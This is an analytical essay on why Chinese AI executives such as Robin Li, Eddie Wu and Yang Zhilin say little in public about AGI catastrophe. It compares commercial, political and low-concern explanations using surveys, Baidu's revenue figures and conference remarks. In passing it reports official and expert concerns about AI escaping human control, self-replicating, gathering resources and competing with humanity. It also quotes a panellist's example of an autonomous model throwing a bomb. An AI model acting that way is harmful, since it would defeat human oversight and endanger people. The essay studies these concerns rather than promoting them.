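# Does an application-first business culture explain why Chinese technology executives say little about AGI risk?

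## What is the silence, and what could explain it?

Several Chinese companies build AI models that come close to the best American ones, yet their founders and chief executives rarely warn in public that the technology could end in catastrophe. Their American counterparts have given such warnings for years. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Kyle Chan (2026) quotes that line in *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times opinion article, and adds that neither China's political leaders nor the founders of its AI companies issue warnings like it.

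AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. Chinese speakers often use the term more loosely, for AI that can do human work. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose views appear in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, finds that Chinese researchers expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. Many Americans instead expect a sudden jump through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese official documents) means that AI systems act beyond human oversight.

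### Whose silence?

The executives in question run nine companies. Baidu (search), Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing), Tencent (games and the messaging app WeChat), ByteDance (short video) and Huawei (telecoms equipment) all had large businesses before the current wave of AI. DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Moonshot and MiniMax are younger and mainly build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that many products run on. Their best-known heads include Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Tang Jie of Zhipu, the founders featured in CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026).

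Many other people in China, including officials, speak about extreme risk, so the silence is visible only when company heads are considered separately. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Wall Street Journal reprint, reports that Xi Jinping told a national AI conference in July 2026 that AI must always stay under human control. It also cites the 2025 safety framework of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which describes an AI that might copy itself, gather resources and compete with humanity for control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American research institute that campaigns on AI risk, quotes Zhang Jun telling the Security Council, as China's ambassador to the United Nations, that mankind must keep the ability to "press the stop button".

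Scientists at universities and state laboratories go further. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued in an interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that safety should come first in any work on superintelligence. China Daily published the interview in English. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, both of Tsinghua University, helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023 and had reached their fifth session by 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Not all such scientists agree. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", though he too wanted limits on systems that could rewrite their own goals, as The Free Press Journal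 reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

Researchers inside the companies are another group. They sometimes speak to reporters, usually anonymously, but they do not set company policy. For example, NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that a DeepSeek engineer rejected the American calls for a slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep AI open and affordable. His chief executive may well agree, but the engineer's view is not evidence of what his chief executive would say in public.

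### What counts as breaking it

"Silence" here means that the founders and chief executives of Chinese AI companies rarely warn the public about catastrophic risk. They and their companies do discuss AGI and safety. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and he thinks Chinese firms take it more seriously than most outsiders believe. Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff in July 2026 that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercialisation, and he listed "extreme safety governance" among four technical priorities, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Liang Wenfeng co-authored a DeepSeek paper that warns of "untrustworthy" behaviour by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to *What happens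 when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), a Bloomberg column in The Korea Times.

None of these statements quite breaks the silence. Calling agents untrustworthy describes a defect that engineers can work on. Tang's letter comes closer, because planning extreme safety measures implies a serious danger, but it was internal, and the reported parts do not describe a catastrophe.

The silence is not total, because one Chinese company head has signed a warning as blunt as most American ones. In March 2024 the Beijing session of IDAIS produced a statement that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, by the research group FAR.AI, lists Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of Zhipu, among the signatories. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the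 Chinese start-up 01.AI, was among the executives and officials with whom the scientists discussed existential risk at the same event. Lee does not count as a second exception, since he joined a discussion but did not issue a warning.

Nobody has rigorously measured how scarce the warnings are, and Chan's statement is an expert's impression. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements on extreme risk from both countries. The Americans it quotes include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told a Senate committee about the threat to humanity as a whole. The individual Chinese people it quotes are all scholars and scientists. This fits the silence but is limited evidence for it, because Wasil and Durgin gave priority to officials and senior academics on the Chinese side and did not claim to be systematic.

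Liang and Tang evidently say more in private than in public. Liang's fullest known statement of his devotion to AGI comes from the leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, and Tang's letter reached outsiders through the Chinese news outlet LatePost. Their public remarks are therefore a poor guide to what they believe, and any explanation of the silence has to allow for a gap between the two.

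### The commercial explanation

Vivian Wang set out the commercial explanation in The New York Times on 4 March 2026, and Malaysia's The Star ran the article the next day as *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026). She starts with China's "hypercompetitive internet economy", in which Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery company Meituan constantly compete for users, now with AI. They therefore add it to things people already use, with assistants in map and shopping apps and medical chatbots that spare patients a hospital queue. Driverless taxis run in more than a dozen cities. Most of the leading models are free, and companies have given away cash and even luxury cars to win downloads.

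According to this argument, people who meet AI in this way come to see it as a convenience. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at the China Europe International Business School in Shanghai, told Wang that consumers find it useful and interesting, and Wang adds that unemployment and inequality still feel remote to them. The state also promotes applications. Xi has said that the industry should "prioritise practical application", and in August 2025 the government published its AI+ initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy and society. Leading American companies have focused more on abstract goals, such as building the most advanced model or reaching AGI.

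Wang was explaining why the Chinese public is optimistic. Extending her explanation to the silence of chief executives requires two more claims. The first is that a company competing on features and price gains nothing by telling its customers that the technology might kill them. The second is that managers who spend their days on user numbers stop thinking about distant dangers. Both claims are plausible, but Wang does not demonstrate either of them.

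Her article also contains the main rival to the commercial explanation. She reports that censors removed posts about self-driving car crashes, that state media compared taxi drivers' worries to the Luddite movement, and that officials "may also be silencing" the pessimists. China allows no independent trade unions, which in the West are among AI's loudest critics. National pride also plays a part, as does the memory of technology making the country richer within one lifetime. Her article therefore doesn't support the view that commerce alone explains the mood.

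### What the survey measures

Wang's central figure comes from a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which 69 per cent of people in China said that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans. KPMG's report on the survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), gives the same figures and ranks China second, behind Nigeria at 74 per cent.

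The wording affects what the 69 per cent figure means. The researchers asked how the benefits compare to the risks "for you personally", and they asked about a specific application of AI, not the technology at large. The 69 per cent includes people who answered "slightly outweigh". Their list of worries had thirteen risks, including hacking, job loss, misinformation and environmental damage, but not loss of control or human extinction. Someone could expect AI to end civilisation in 2050 and still truthfully answer that a particular tool does her more good than harm.

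Countries differ less in how much people worry. In China, 67 per cent reported moderate or high concern about the listed risks, the lowest share of all 47 countries, compared with an average of 79 per cent in advanced economies. So China differs from the rest mainly in how much benefit people see. KPMG's summary sheet for China, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), also reports that only 10 per cent think the risks outweigh the benefits and that 69 per cent believe current safeguards are sufficient. A purely commercial explanation does not easily account for that last figure, which suggests that part of the optimism rests on trust in regulation. Wang also found in interviews that some parents let their children use AI toys because they assume the government would not permit harmful ones.

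Stanford's AI Index for 2026 shows a gap of similar size, with more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents calling AI more beneficial than harmful, against fewer than 45 per cent of Americans. Qian, who cites it in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, doubts that the result can be taken at face value. Many Chinese people lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and in such a population, she writes, "optimism and fear can look identical from the outside", because people who are afraid of being left behind also rush to adopt the new tool. About the executives' silence, the polls show only that a Chinese company head who warned of catastrophe would be addressing an audience that mostly likes the product.

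### Three explanations and what each predicts

The **business culture** explanation is that executives are quiet about AGI risk because their companies depend on deployment, revenue and low prices, and talking about distant dangers brings in no money. If so, they should say little about AGI's promise either, since that doesn't sell subscriptions. Heads of sales-led firms should say less than heads of research-led ones, so Baidu's Robin Li, who urges the industry to compete on applications rather than models, should say less than Liang. Executives should be as quiet abroad as at home, because their business is the same in both places, and a change in the government's tone should not affect how much they say.

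**Censorship and political caution.** Censorship is when the state, or a platform following its rules, removes or bans speech. Political caution is when speakers avoid a subject for fear of official displeasure, without being ordered to. Either would produce silence. If the subject itself is off limits, scientists should also avoid it, official texts should omit it, and posts about it should disappear. Executives should speak more freely in Paris or San Francisco than in Beijing, and what they say should change with the official line.

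The warnings from Xi, the CAC and Zeng Yi are evidence against a general ban on discussing the risk, but executives may still have reason to be more cautious than officials. A minister who warns of loss of control shows that the state is dealing with the problem, whereas a founder who says the same thing may seem to accuse his own company, or its regulator, of negligence.

**Low concern.** Executives may be quiet because they do not think the danger is near. If so, we would expect them to give reasons when asked and to warn more often as their models approach the frontier. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave such a reason. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers that worry American companies, and said Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks", according to The Korea Times, citing Reuters. Engineers at leading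 Chinese laboratories told The Wall Street Journal that they trail the Americans by months or more and that an existential threat looks distant. Chan says Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but expect its runaway stage to be a long way off because they have less computing power.

Lily Kuo describes another reason for calm in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026). She writes that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. People who are calm because Chinese models lag should grow nervous as the models catch up, but those who trust the state to switch off a dangerous AI have no reason to, however capable it becomes. So if warnings don't increase as the gap closes, that counts against the belief that danger is far away as an explanation for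 the calm, but not against trust in state control.

### Why silence alone cannot decide

All three explanations predict silence, so observing it does not help us tell which is true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each explanation has a one-in-three chance of being true, and that a typical executive would stay quiet with 90 per cent probability under any of them. After we observe a quiet executive, each explanation still has a one-in-three chance, and observing fifty more would not change that.

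Now suppose she finds an executive who talks about catastrophe much more openly abroad than at home. Say, again with invented figures, that this would happen 40 per cent of the time if political caution keeps him quiet at home, and 10 per cent of the time if the cause is either business culture or low concern. The same multiplication raises the probability of political caution from 33 to 67 per cent and cuts each of the others to 17. Her estimates changed because of the four-to-one ratio, not because the speech was striking.

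If she had found no difference between what the executive said at home and abroad, that would have been weak evidence against political caution. The probability of that result is 60 per cent if caution explains the silence and 90 per cent under the other explanations, so the probability of caution would fall only to 25 per cent. A second executive who spoke freely abroad would strengthen the evidence for caution from four to one to sixteen to one, provided he decided to do so independently. If both men spoke from the same briefing, the second would add little evidence.

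In real cases, the three causes are hard to separate because they influence one another. The state helps decide what is profitable. Afra Wang, a technology writer, argues in *Mandate of AI* that in Silicon Valley the industry defines the future, while in China the state defines it and uses the industry to carry it out. The AI+ initiative turns an official preference for applications into a commercial opportunity, so an executive who talks about factories and hospitals instead of extinction is both selling his product and following the official line. That line also changes with the economy. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describe China's AI policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth, driven by the state of the economy and by how confident the country's leaders feel about its technology. Because commercial incentives often change when political signals do, "no shift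 with political signals" is hard to test.

Low concern about AGI risk also overlaps with commercial motives. Chorzempa reports that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can rely on American work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A founder who thinks this way may take the danger seriously but expect others to pay for reducing it. The shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls worsen, makes runaway AI seem remote and also favours companies that earn money from smaller, cheaper models.

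The useful evidence therefore comes from moments when the possible causes would have different effects on what executives say. One came in July 2026, when Xi mentioned loss of control. This made the subject safer to raise but did not change commercial pressures such as the price of chatbots. If political caution had been keeping executives quiet, some of them should have begun to speak in the following months.

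## What does Baidu's Robin Li mean by putting applications before models?

Robin Li, the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, is a prominent advocate of the application-first view, which holds that AI creates value through products in use, so companies should compete on products rather than model capability. If a product-focused business culture explains any Chinese executive's silence about AGI risk, it should explain his. He has also answered direct questions about AGI and about danger, in China and abroad, so we can check whether this view is related to how he thinks about catastrophe.

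### How his line developed

In November 2023 Li told the X-Lake Forum in Shenzhen that Chinese companies had launched 238 large language models by October, up from 79 in June, but that the public knew of hardly any successful applications. He called the repeated development of such models "a huge waste of social resources" and asked for a million "AI-native" applications, meaning products built on abilities that only the new models have. According to the South China Morning Post, which Baidu's rival Alibaba owns, Li also complained that companies and cities were hoarding chips to train models from scratch. He expected these models to have too few parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to develop "emergent abilities", skills that appear only in large models. He wanted the government to support demand by encouraging companies to build on existing models.

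At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Li said that both open-source and closed-source models were useless without applications, according to Liu (2024) in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*. One of his examples was a model that handles a delivery order in 19 seconds instead of three minutes. Chen (2024) reports in *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting* that Li also warned against the "super app trap" of judging success by a billion daily users. Other companies at the conference described their routes to AGI.

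By April 2025, Li had extended this judgement to chips. He told Baidu's Create developer conference in Wuhan that without applications, models and chips are "essentially meaningless", however advanced they are (Zhang, 2025, *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*). Baidu launched two new models at the same event.

In a November 2025 interview with Time magazine, published the following January as *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society* (Campbell, 2026), Li explained how he reconciles putting applications first with developing models. Baidu picks the products it cares about and trains its model, Ernie, to be good at what they need. One is the "digital human", an artificial presenter who sells goods in live online broadcasts. These presenters need persuasive scripts, so Baidu worked on Ernie's creative writing. Baidu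 has therefore continued to train models while using its applications to decide what to train them to do.

Li's complaint changed in 2026. At Create in May, he proposed that the industry count "daily active agents", the AI agents that do work and deliver results each day. He argued that the usual measure, tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes and customers pay for), records cost and not value (Baidu, 2026). At the Baidu World conference on 12 November, he asked why companies were spending more and more on tokens while their revenue and profit did not grow. He compared them to factories that had installed a new electric motor without redesigning the factory around it, according to *百度要建AI新工厂* (魏 and 鲁, 2026), an article in a Beijing business newspaper.

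On 17 November, Li joined a panel at the APEC CEO summit in Shenzhen. Wang Xingxing, the founder of robot maker Unitree, called the moment "most exciting", while Li called it "most urgent", according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026). Li asked whether companies earned more after adopting AI. "For most, the answer is no," he said, and if that did not change, the fear of an AI bubble "could well become a reality", as CNA's *Head of China's Baidu warns of AI 'bubble' ahead of APEC talks* quotes him. In 2023 he had complained that China had too few applications, but now his concern was that most companies using AI were not earning more from it.

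### The economic argument

Li's reasoning starts from the number of competing models. When many companies offer models of similar ability, customers can easily switch, so prices fall until no company can charge much more than its running costs. *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'* (Confino, 2023) noted that analysts already found the Chinese models too similar in late 2023. Li told a summit in Dubai in February 2025 that the cost of inference, or running a trained model, had dropped by more than 90 per cent in a year, according to KrASIA's *"You just cannot stop investing," says Baidu's Robin Li*. Cheaper models help everyone who builds on them but hurt companies that sell only models. Profit should then go to firms with something harder to copy, such as knowledge of how a particular port or hospital works.

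Li usually compares AI to smartphones. A few mobile operating systems survived, and apps such as Uber and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, grew large on top of them. He expects the same of AI, with only a few foundation models surviving and many successful businesses in applications.

Li told Campbell that the AI industry is currently a pyramid in which chips take most of the value, models perhaps a tenth as much and applications less still, and he called this unhealthy. Suppose chip makers earn 100, model companies 10 and application companies 5. The people who use AI are then paying far less than the industry spends on chips. He calls this a bubble because the rest of the money has to come from investors or from the profits of older businesses, and either source could stop.

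Li himself has pointed out a weakness in the argument for putting applications first. At Create 2025 he called better models a double-edged sword, because they make new applications possible but can also make existing ones obsolete, TechNode (2025) reported. For example, a company might sell a tool for summarising contracts. If next year's general model summarises contracts on request, the tool will be worth little, and customers will pay the model's owner instead. Li advised developers to find the right use, pick the right model and "learn a little about fine-tuning", which is extra training on a narrow task. Fine-tuning helps only until a general model can do the task without it. If general models often replace applications this way, competing on models is the sensible strategy.

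AI may be damaging the search product that paid for Baidu's work on AI. Baidu's advertising revenue has been shrinking, and an analyst at CCB International blames AI-generated search answers for taking the space where adverts used to appear, according to etailment's *Baidu* (2026), a German report that draws on the South China Morning Post. Baidu attributes the decline to a weak economy, changing competition and its decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term income.

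DeepSeek's success weakens Li's claim that training dozens of similar models was wasteful. The company was one of the newcomers of 2023, and its models shook the industry in January 2025. Nobody knew in advance which models would succeed, so if Chinese companies had followed Li's advice in 2023, the country might have had fewer chances of producing a DeepSeek. The smartphone comparison also supports his argument less than it seems to, since Apple and Google, which control the two surviving operating systems, are worth far more than almost any company that makes apps for them.

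The APEC panel's evidence that most companies have adopted AI and earned nothing from it could mean that applications are less valuable than Li supposed. Li concludes instead that companies have not reorganised themselves enough. He may be right, and Lei Jun, who runs the electronics maker Xiaomi, agreed with him in Shenzhen that few applications make a profit, according to *百度董座示警AI恐吹起泡沫…應用滲透率低 沒解決都是白搭* from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. But Li's motor-and-factory explanation is hard to disprove, because any company's lack of gains can be blamed on too little reorganisation. In the same remarks Li said that prices for computing power were rising fast, which favours the companies at the bottom of his pyramid.

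### What Baidu sells

Li has a commercial stake in this argument, and Baidu's accounts show where its money comes from. The figures below are from Baidu's (2026) third-quarter results, published on 16 November. They exclude iQIYI, Baidu's video-streaming arm, and the split between AI and older business is based on unaudited internal accounts.

| Revenue, billion yuan | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change on the year |
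|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 7.3 | 8.2 | +94% |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0% |
| AI-based marketing services | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | −15% |
| All AI-powered business | 9.6 | 12.5 | 13.2 | +37% |
| Older ("legacy") business | 12.5 | 10.4 | 9.4 | −24% |
| Other | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | −7% |
| Total without iQIYI | 24.7 | 25.2 | 25.0 | +1% |

AI now accounts for 53 per cent of this revenue, up from 39 per cent a year earlier. Cloud infrastructure grew by 4 billion yuan, more than the 3.6 billion growth of the AI business as a whole. Within it, revenue from renting out GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, rose by 191 per cent. The applications that Li has promoted for three years brought in 2.6 billion, about a tenth of the total and the same as a year earlier. Li calls chips meaningless without applications, but Baidu's AI growth comes mainly from renting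 out chips. He could fairly reply that customers rent them to run applications, though at Baidu the value is still being captured at the bottom of the pyramid, in infrastructure.

Baidu's total revenue, including iQIYI, fell by 1 per cent to 30.8 billion yuan, the sixth quarterly fall in a row according to CNA, and its operating margin was 2 per cent. These results give its executives good reason to talk about returns.

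Baidu's position among model makers has also changed. It was the first big Chinese technology company to launch a chatbot, in March 2023, and at the Shenzhen forum Li claimed that developers used Ernie more than the 200 other models combined. He spoke a month after Baidu released Ernie 4.0, when Baidu led the market and it suited the company to tell others to stop building models. By February 2025, according to Lim's *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (2025), Li was defending Baidu's spending on AI as DeepSeek drew attention away and Apple reportedly looked elsewhere for a Chinese partner. In November 2026 Baidu unveiled a preview of ERNIE 5.5 Flash and said that the model ranked second among open-source models worldwide on one leaderboard for web programming. The launch caused less excitement than those of earlier generations, according to wallstreet-online's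 *KI-Hammer bei Baidu*, which names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as the rivals pressing Baidu. Because Baidu is no longer clearly ahead, it suits the company if customers care less about whose model is best.

Li has changed his position on issues where Baidu's interests changed. In July 2024 he argued that closed models were stronger and cheaper for businesses to run, and called open-source ones an "intellectual tax". By his interview with Time, Baidu was releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and he said that more people try a model when it is open. Since October 2026 Baidu has run a marketplace, Token Exchange, where customers buy access to many companies' models. Li promoted it in the same APEC talk in which he warned of a bubble, according to Inc. Russia.

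Still, he has held to the central idea both when Baidu led and when it trailed, which suggests that he believes it. He was not always so dismissive of AGI, though. In May 2023 he told Baidu's staff that computing power would not guarantee them the lead in *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, because a company can buy chips but has to build its own ability to innovate. The speech appears in 腾讯's *李彦宏内部讲话:也许很快赶上ChatGPT 也许永远赶不上* (2023). He may have meant only large general-purpose models, but he evidently wanted Baidu to lead in the technology.

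### What he has said about AGI

Reports that Li put AGI more than ten years away are accurate. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that others were predicting two years or five, but "I think [it] is more than 10 years away". NBC Bay Area carried a CNBC account with the full quotation. Li defined AGI as AI that is as smart as a human, and said that the best models were far from it and that nobody knew how to get there. He added that his own fear was that the technology was improving too slowly. Yicai Global's *AI Tech Is Not Improving Fast Enough, Baidu CEO Says* also reports his AGI timeline and his fear of slow progress.

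Eighteen months later Li told Campbell, "I don't think about AGI a lot". He also said he was not convinced that there could be a "so-called AGI", by which he meant one model that is better than anyone at everything. This is a much higher standard than the one he used in Paris. AI could match people at most intellectual work, or be dangerous, without beating every expert in every field, so doubting this strongest version of AGI is not a reason to doubt the ordinary one.

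His reason for doubt was that even someone as clever as Einstein cannot solve a problem he does not know exists, and he thinks American engineers have never seen many of the problems in Chinese factories. This is a good point about products, but it is weaker as reassurance about powerful AI, because an agent that can explore its surroundings can find the problems for itself. Li has described such agents. At Create in May 2026, where his theme was "self-evolution", he said agents were turning from things that respond to instructions into new entities that learn from their environment, improve themselves and carry out complex tasks on their own initiative, according to HK01's *8歲也能寫APP？李彥宏指AI走向應用* (2026).

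Li promoted Baidu's agent Famou by saying that such agents can evolve without limit wherever their results can be checked and fed back to them. In practice, Famou does narrow tasks, such as assigning 404 jobs to 82 moulding machines, which raised output by 6.31 per cent. This is far from the runaway improvement that worries American laboratories. But Baidu also advertised Famou's first place on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, a skill AI would need to build better AI.

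### What he has said about danger

Li made his broadest statement on danger at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin on 18 May 2023. He said the greatest danger for humanity lies in stagnation and a lack of invention, not in the uncertainty that innovation brings. China Daily's *Baidu CEO* (2023) paraphrases the remark alongside his claim that large models would create jobs, not reduce them. The reported context is therefore employment, and he did not say which uncertainties he meant.

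The comparison does not fully answer concerns about catastrophic risk, because a country that stagnates for ten years can start inventing again, while people cannot recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control. Someone who thinks the chance of such an outcome is close to zero can ignore this difference. Li may well think so, but he did not argue it in Tianjin.

Five weeks later his tone was more official. At a World Internet Conference event in Shandong he called for laws, ethical standards and priority for "risk prevention", with room for experiment and correction, according to China Daily (2023). That July the government made Baidu a leader of its task force on standards for large models, so Li was helping to write the rules as well as following them. In TIME's *Robin Li*, he said the group's mood had become "more build-than-regulate".

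When asked directly about worries, Li talks about products. In Dubai in 2025, he answered a question about concerns over AI by talking about Baidu's driverless taxis. He said people tolerate few accidents from such cars, so the company had to put passengers' safety first or lose their trust, according to the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通. He conceded to Campbell that AI would reduce employment in the near term, a clear change from what he said in Tianjin.

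In the same interview he mentioned the American campaign of early 2023 to delay new models for six months. "But nothing really happened in China," he said, where regulations were already guiding new technology. He favours guardrails but wants regulators to stay half a step behind developers, because they cannot be expected to understand the technology better than the people who build it. That approach works for driverless taxis, because every other city can learn from an accident in one, but not for the kind of failure that supporters of the delay feared, which nobody would survive or be able to reverse.

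### Left out or answered?

Li has said when he expected AGI to arrive, at least as of 2024, but he does not discuss loss of control or human extinction in any of these speeches or interviews, Chinese or English.

Li's doubts about AGI also support his business argument. He concedes that a better model can make an application redundant, and AGI would be the extreme case, a model able to do the work of nearly every application. Companies should put applications first only if that model is distant or impossible. If Li warned that AGI might soon be dangerous, he would be conceding that it might come soon, and so telling Baidu's customers and developers that what they are building may not last. This is a more specific commercial reason for silence than the idea that fear does not sell, and it also explains why he shows as little interest in AGI's promise as in its risks. It does not establish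 whether his doubts led to the strategy or came from it.

Political caution explains less in Li's case. He made his frankest remarks on AGI in Paris and in an American magazine, where he sounded more sceptical than at home but no more worried, which is weak evidence against that explanation. The APEC panel adds a little more evidence. Xi had already raised the risks of AI himself, and his talks with Donald Trump that week were expected to cover them. The moderator asked Li an open question about the state of AI in the world, which gave him room to discuss those risks, but he warned about profits instead.

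## Do other Chinese AI leaders talk about AGI and its dangers?

Robin Li's lack of interest in AGI is unusual among the heads of China's AI companies. Several of his rivals often name AGI as their goal in interviews, podcasts and speeches, but they say much less about its dangers.

*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) collects several of these statements. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, said in a podcast that he and his colleagues founded the company to find out what AGI is, not simply to make money. Yang Zhilin chose the name Moonshot because he saw reaching AGI as a moonshot. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds that Yang called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI with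 the Long March, the Communist army's retreat across China in the 1930s. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, spoke of research on superintelligence and "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI that is much cleverer than people in line with human wishes.

The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Chan shows that officials usually mean this. After the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used the term in 2023, People's Daily contrasted it with AI that does only one task. This ambiguity doesn't affect the founders' statements, because Liang used the English letters "AGI" and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined his terms.

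Neither Chan nor the ChinaTalk contributor quotes the heads of Tencent, ByteDance or Huawei on AGI. These companies earn their money from other businesses, so their absence fits a commercial explanation, although both writers chose striking remarks and did not survey every executive. But Alibaba also earns its money from other businesses, and Wu has made the boldest claims about AGI of all.

### Eddie Wu's speech on superintelligence

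Wu rarely speaks in public, but on 24 September 2025 he devoted his speech at Alibaba's annual Yunqi conference to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people. He said AGI now looked inevitable and would be only the beginning. The technology writer Afra Wang, who published the speech in English with a commentary, believes no major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence before.

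Wu expects AI to develop in three stages. First, models learn from the written record of human knowledge. Next, they learn to act by using tools and writing code, until anyone can direct what amounts to a team of engineers. In the last stage, AI would improve itself by taking in raw data from the physical world instead of people's summaries of it, then retraining itself and redesigning its own architecture. Wu gave the example of a car company whose managers plan next year's model from customer surveys and meetings. He said a superintelligence with all the underlying data could design a far better car.

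Wu promised that AGI would free people from up to 80 per cent of routine tasks, and that superintelligence would cure diseases, invent materials and help with climate change. The final stage of his plan is recursive self-improvement, yet he named no dangers in the speech. He then discussed Alibaba's cloud business, which he wants to become the platform for other people's AI, and the company's three-year investment of 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion).

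Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk and published Afra Wang's column there, linked the rise in Alibaba's share price to growth in its cloud business and to the repeated spending pledge. He found Wu's delivery sincere, but thought investors' enthusiasm was probably the best explanation for Alibaba's new language. We can't tell from the share price whether he is right, because investors heard about cloud growth, spending and superintelligence together and may have cared only about the first two.

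Wu had already described AGI as a business in early 2025. According to the ChinaTalk contributor, he said AGI would be able to do more than 80 per cent of what people can do. He reasoned that because wages make up half of the world's economic output, achieving AGI would create the world's largest industry. Talking about AGI is compatible with Wu's focus on selling products, because he sees AGI as the biggest product.

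Afra Wang also explains why such a speech came so late. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's financial regulators, and the planned stock market listing of its affiliate Ant collapsed. Large companies then avoided grand visions and talked instead about compliance and stability. If she is right, political caution discouraged even hopeful talk about the future, but by 2025 it no longer did.

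### What the speakers at AGI-Next discussed

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave talks. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of the event, and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has a longer version of the panel discussion. The summit was about AGI and the speakers included people trying to build it, so it was a natural place to discuss the dangers.

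The speakers mostly discussed how to build and sell models. Tang recalled that Zhipu bet on coding after learning that chat alone solved few real problems, and that users then complained its model could not program a playable version of the game Plants vs. Zombies. Yang's talk was full of formulas and included a training method that made learning from each token twice as efficient. Lin said phone makers had asked Alibaba for a model small enough for their devices.

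The panel's moderator asked how companies would specialise, what the next technical breakthrough would be and where agents were heading. He also asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in three to five years, and Lin put the chance at 20 per cent. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026), a news report on the summit, led with the move from chatbots to agents and the gap with the best American models.

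When the panellists mentioned risk, they nearly always meant the risk that a research project or an investment would fail. Yao regretted that Chinese researchers prefer "safer problems", which others have already shown to be solvable. Tang praised younger colleagues for taking risks.

Lin was the only panellist who raised a physical danger. He called it a critical next step for models to respond to their surroundings without waiting for instructions, but he said this would make "behavioral safety" a bigger issue than content safety, which concerns what a model says. He worried that a model might, for example, throw a bomb into a conference venue. He said developers would have to give models good values as well as abilities, as parents do with a child.

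Lin's warning takes up four sentences in a transcript of several thousand words. The moderator did not pursue it and instead asked which form of self-learning would succeed first. ChinaTalk's editors cut the transcript by half and removed Lin's remark, so anyone who read only their version would think the panel had ignored the subject.

Yang, the only chief executive among the speakers, came closest to the subject when he quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot. He said that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that people must not let fear halt progress. He did not say what there was to fear. Li had made a similar argument in Tianjin in 2023, when he called stagnation the greatest danger.

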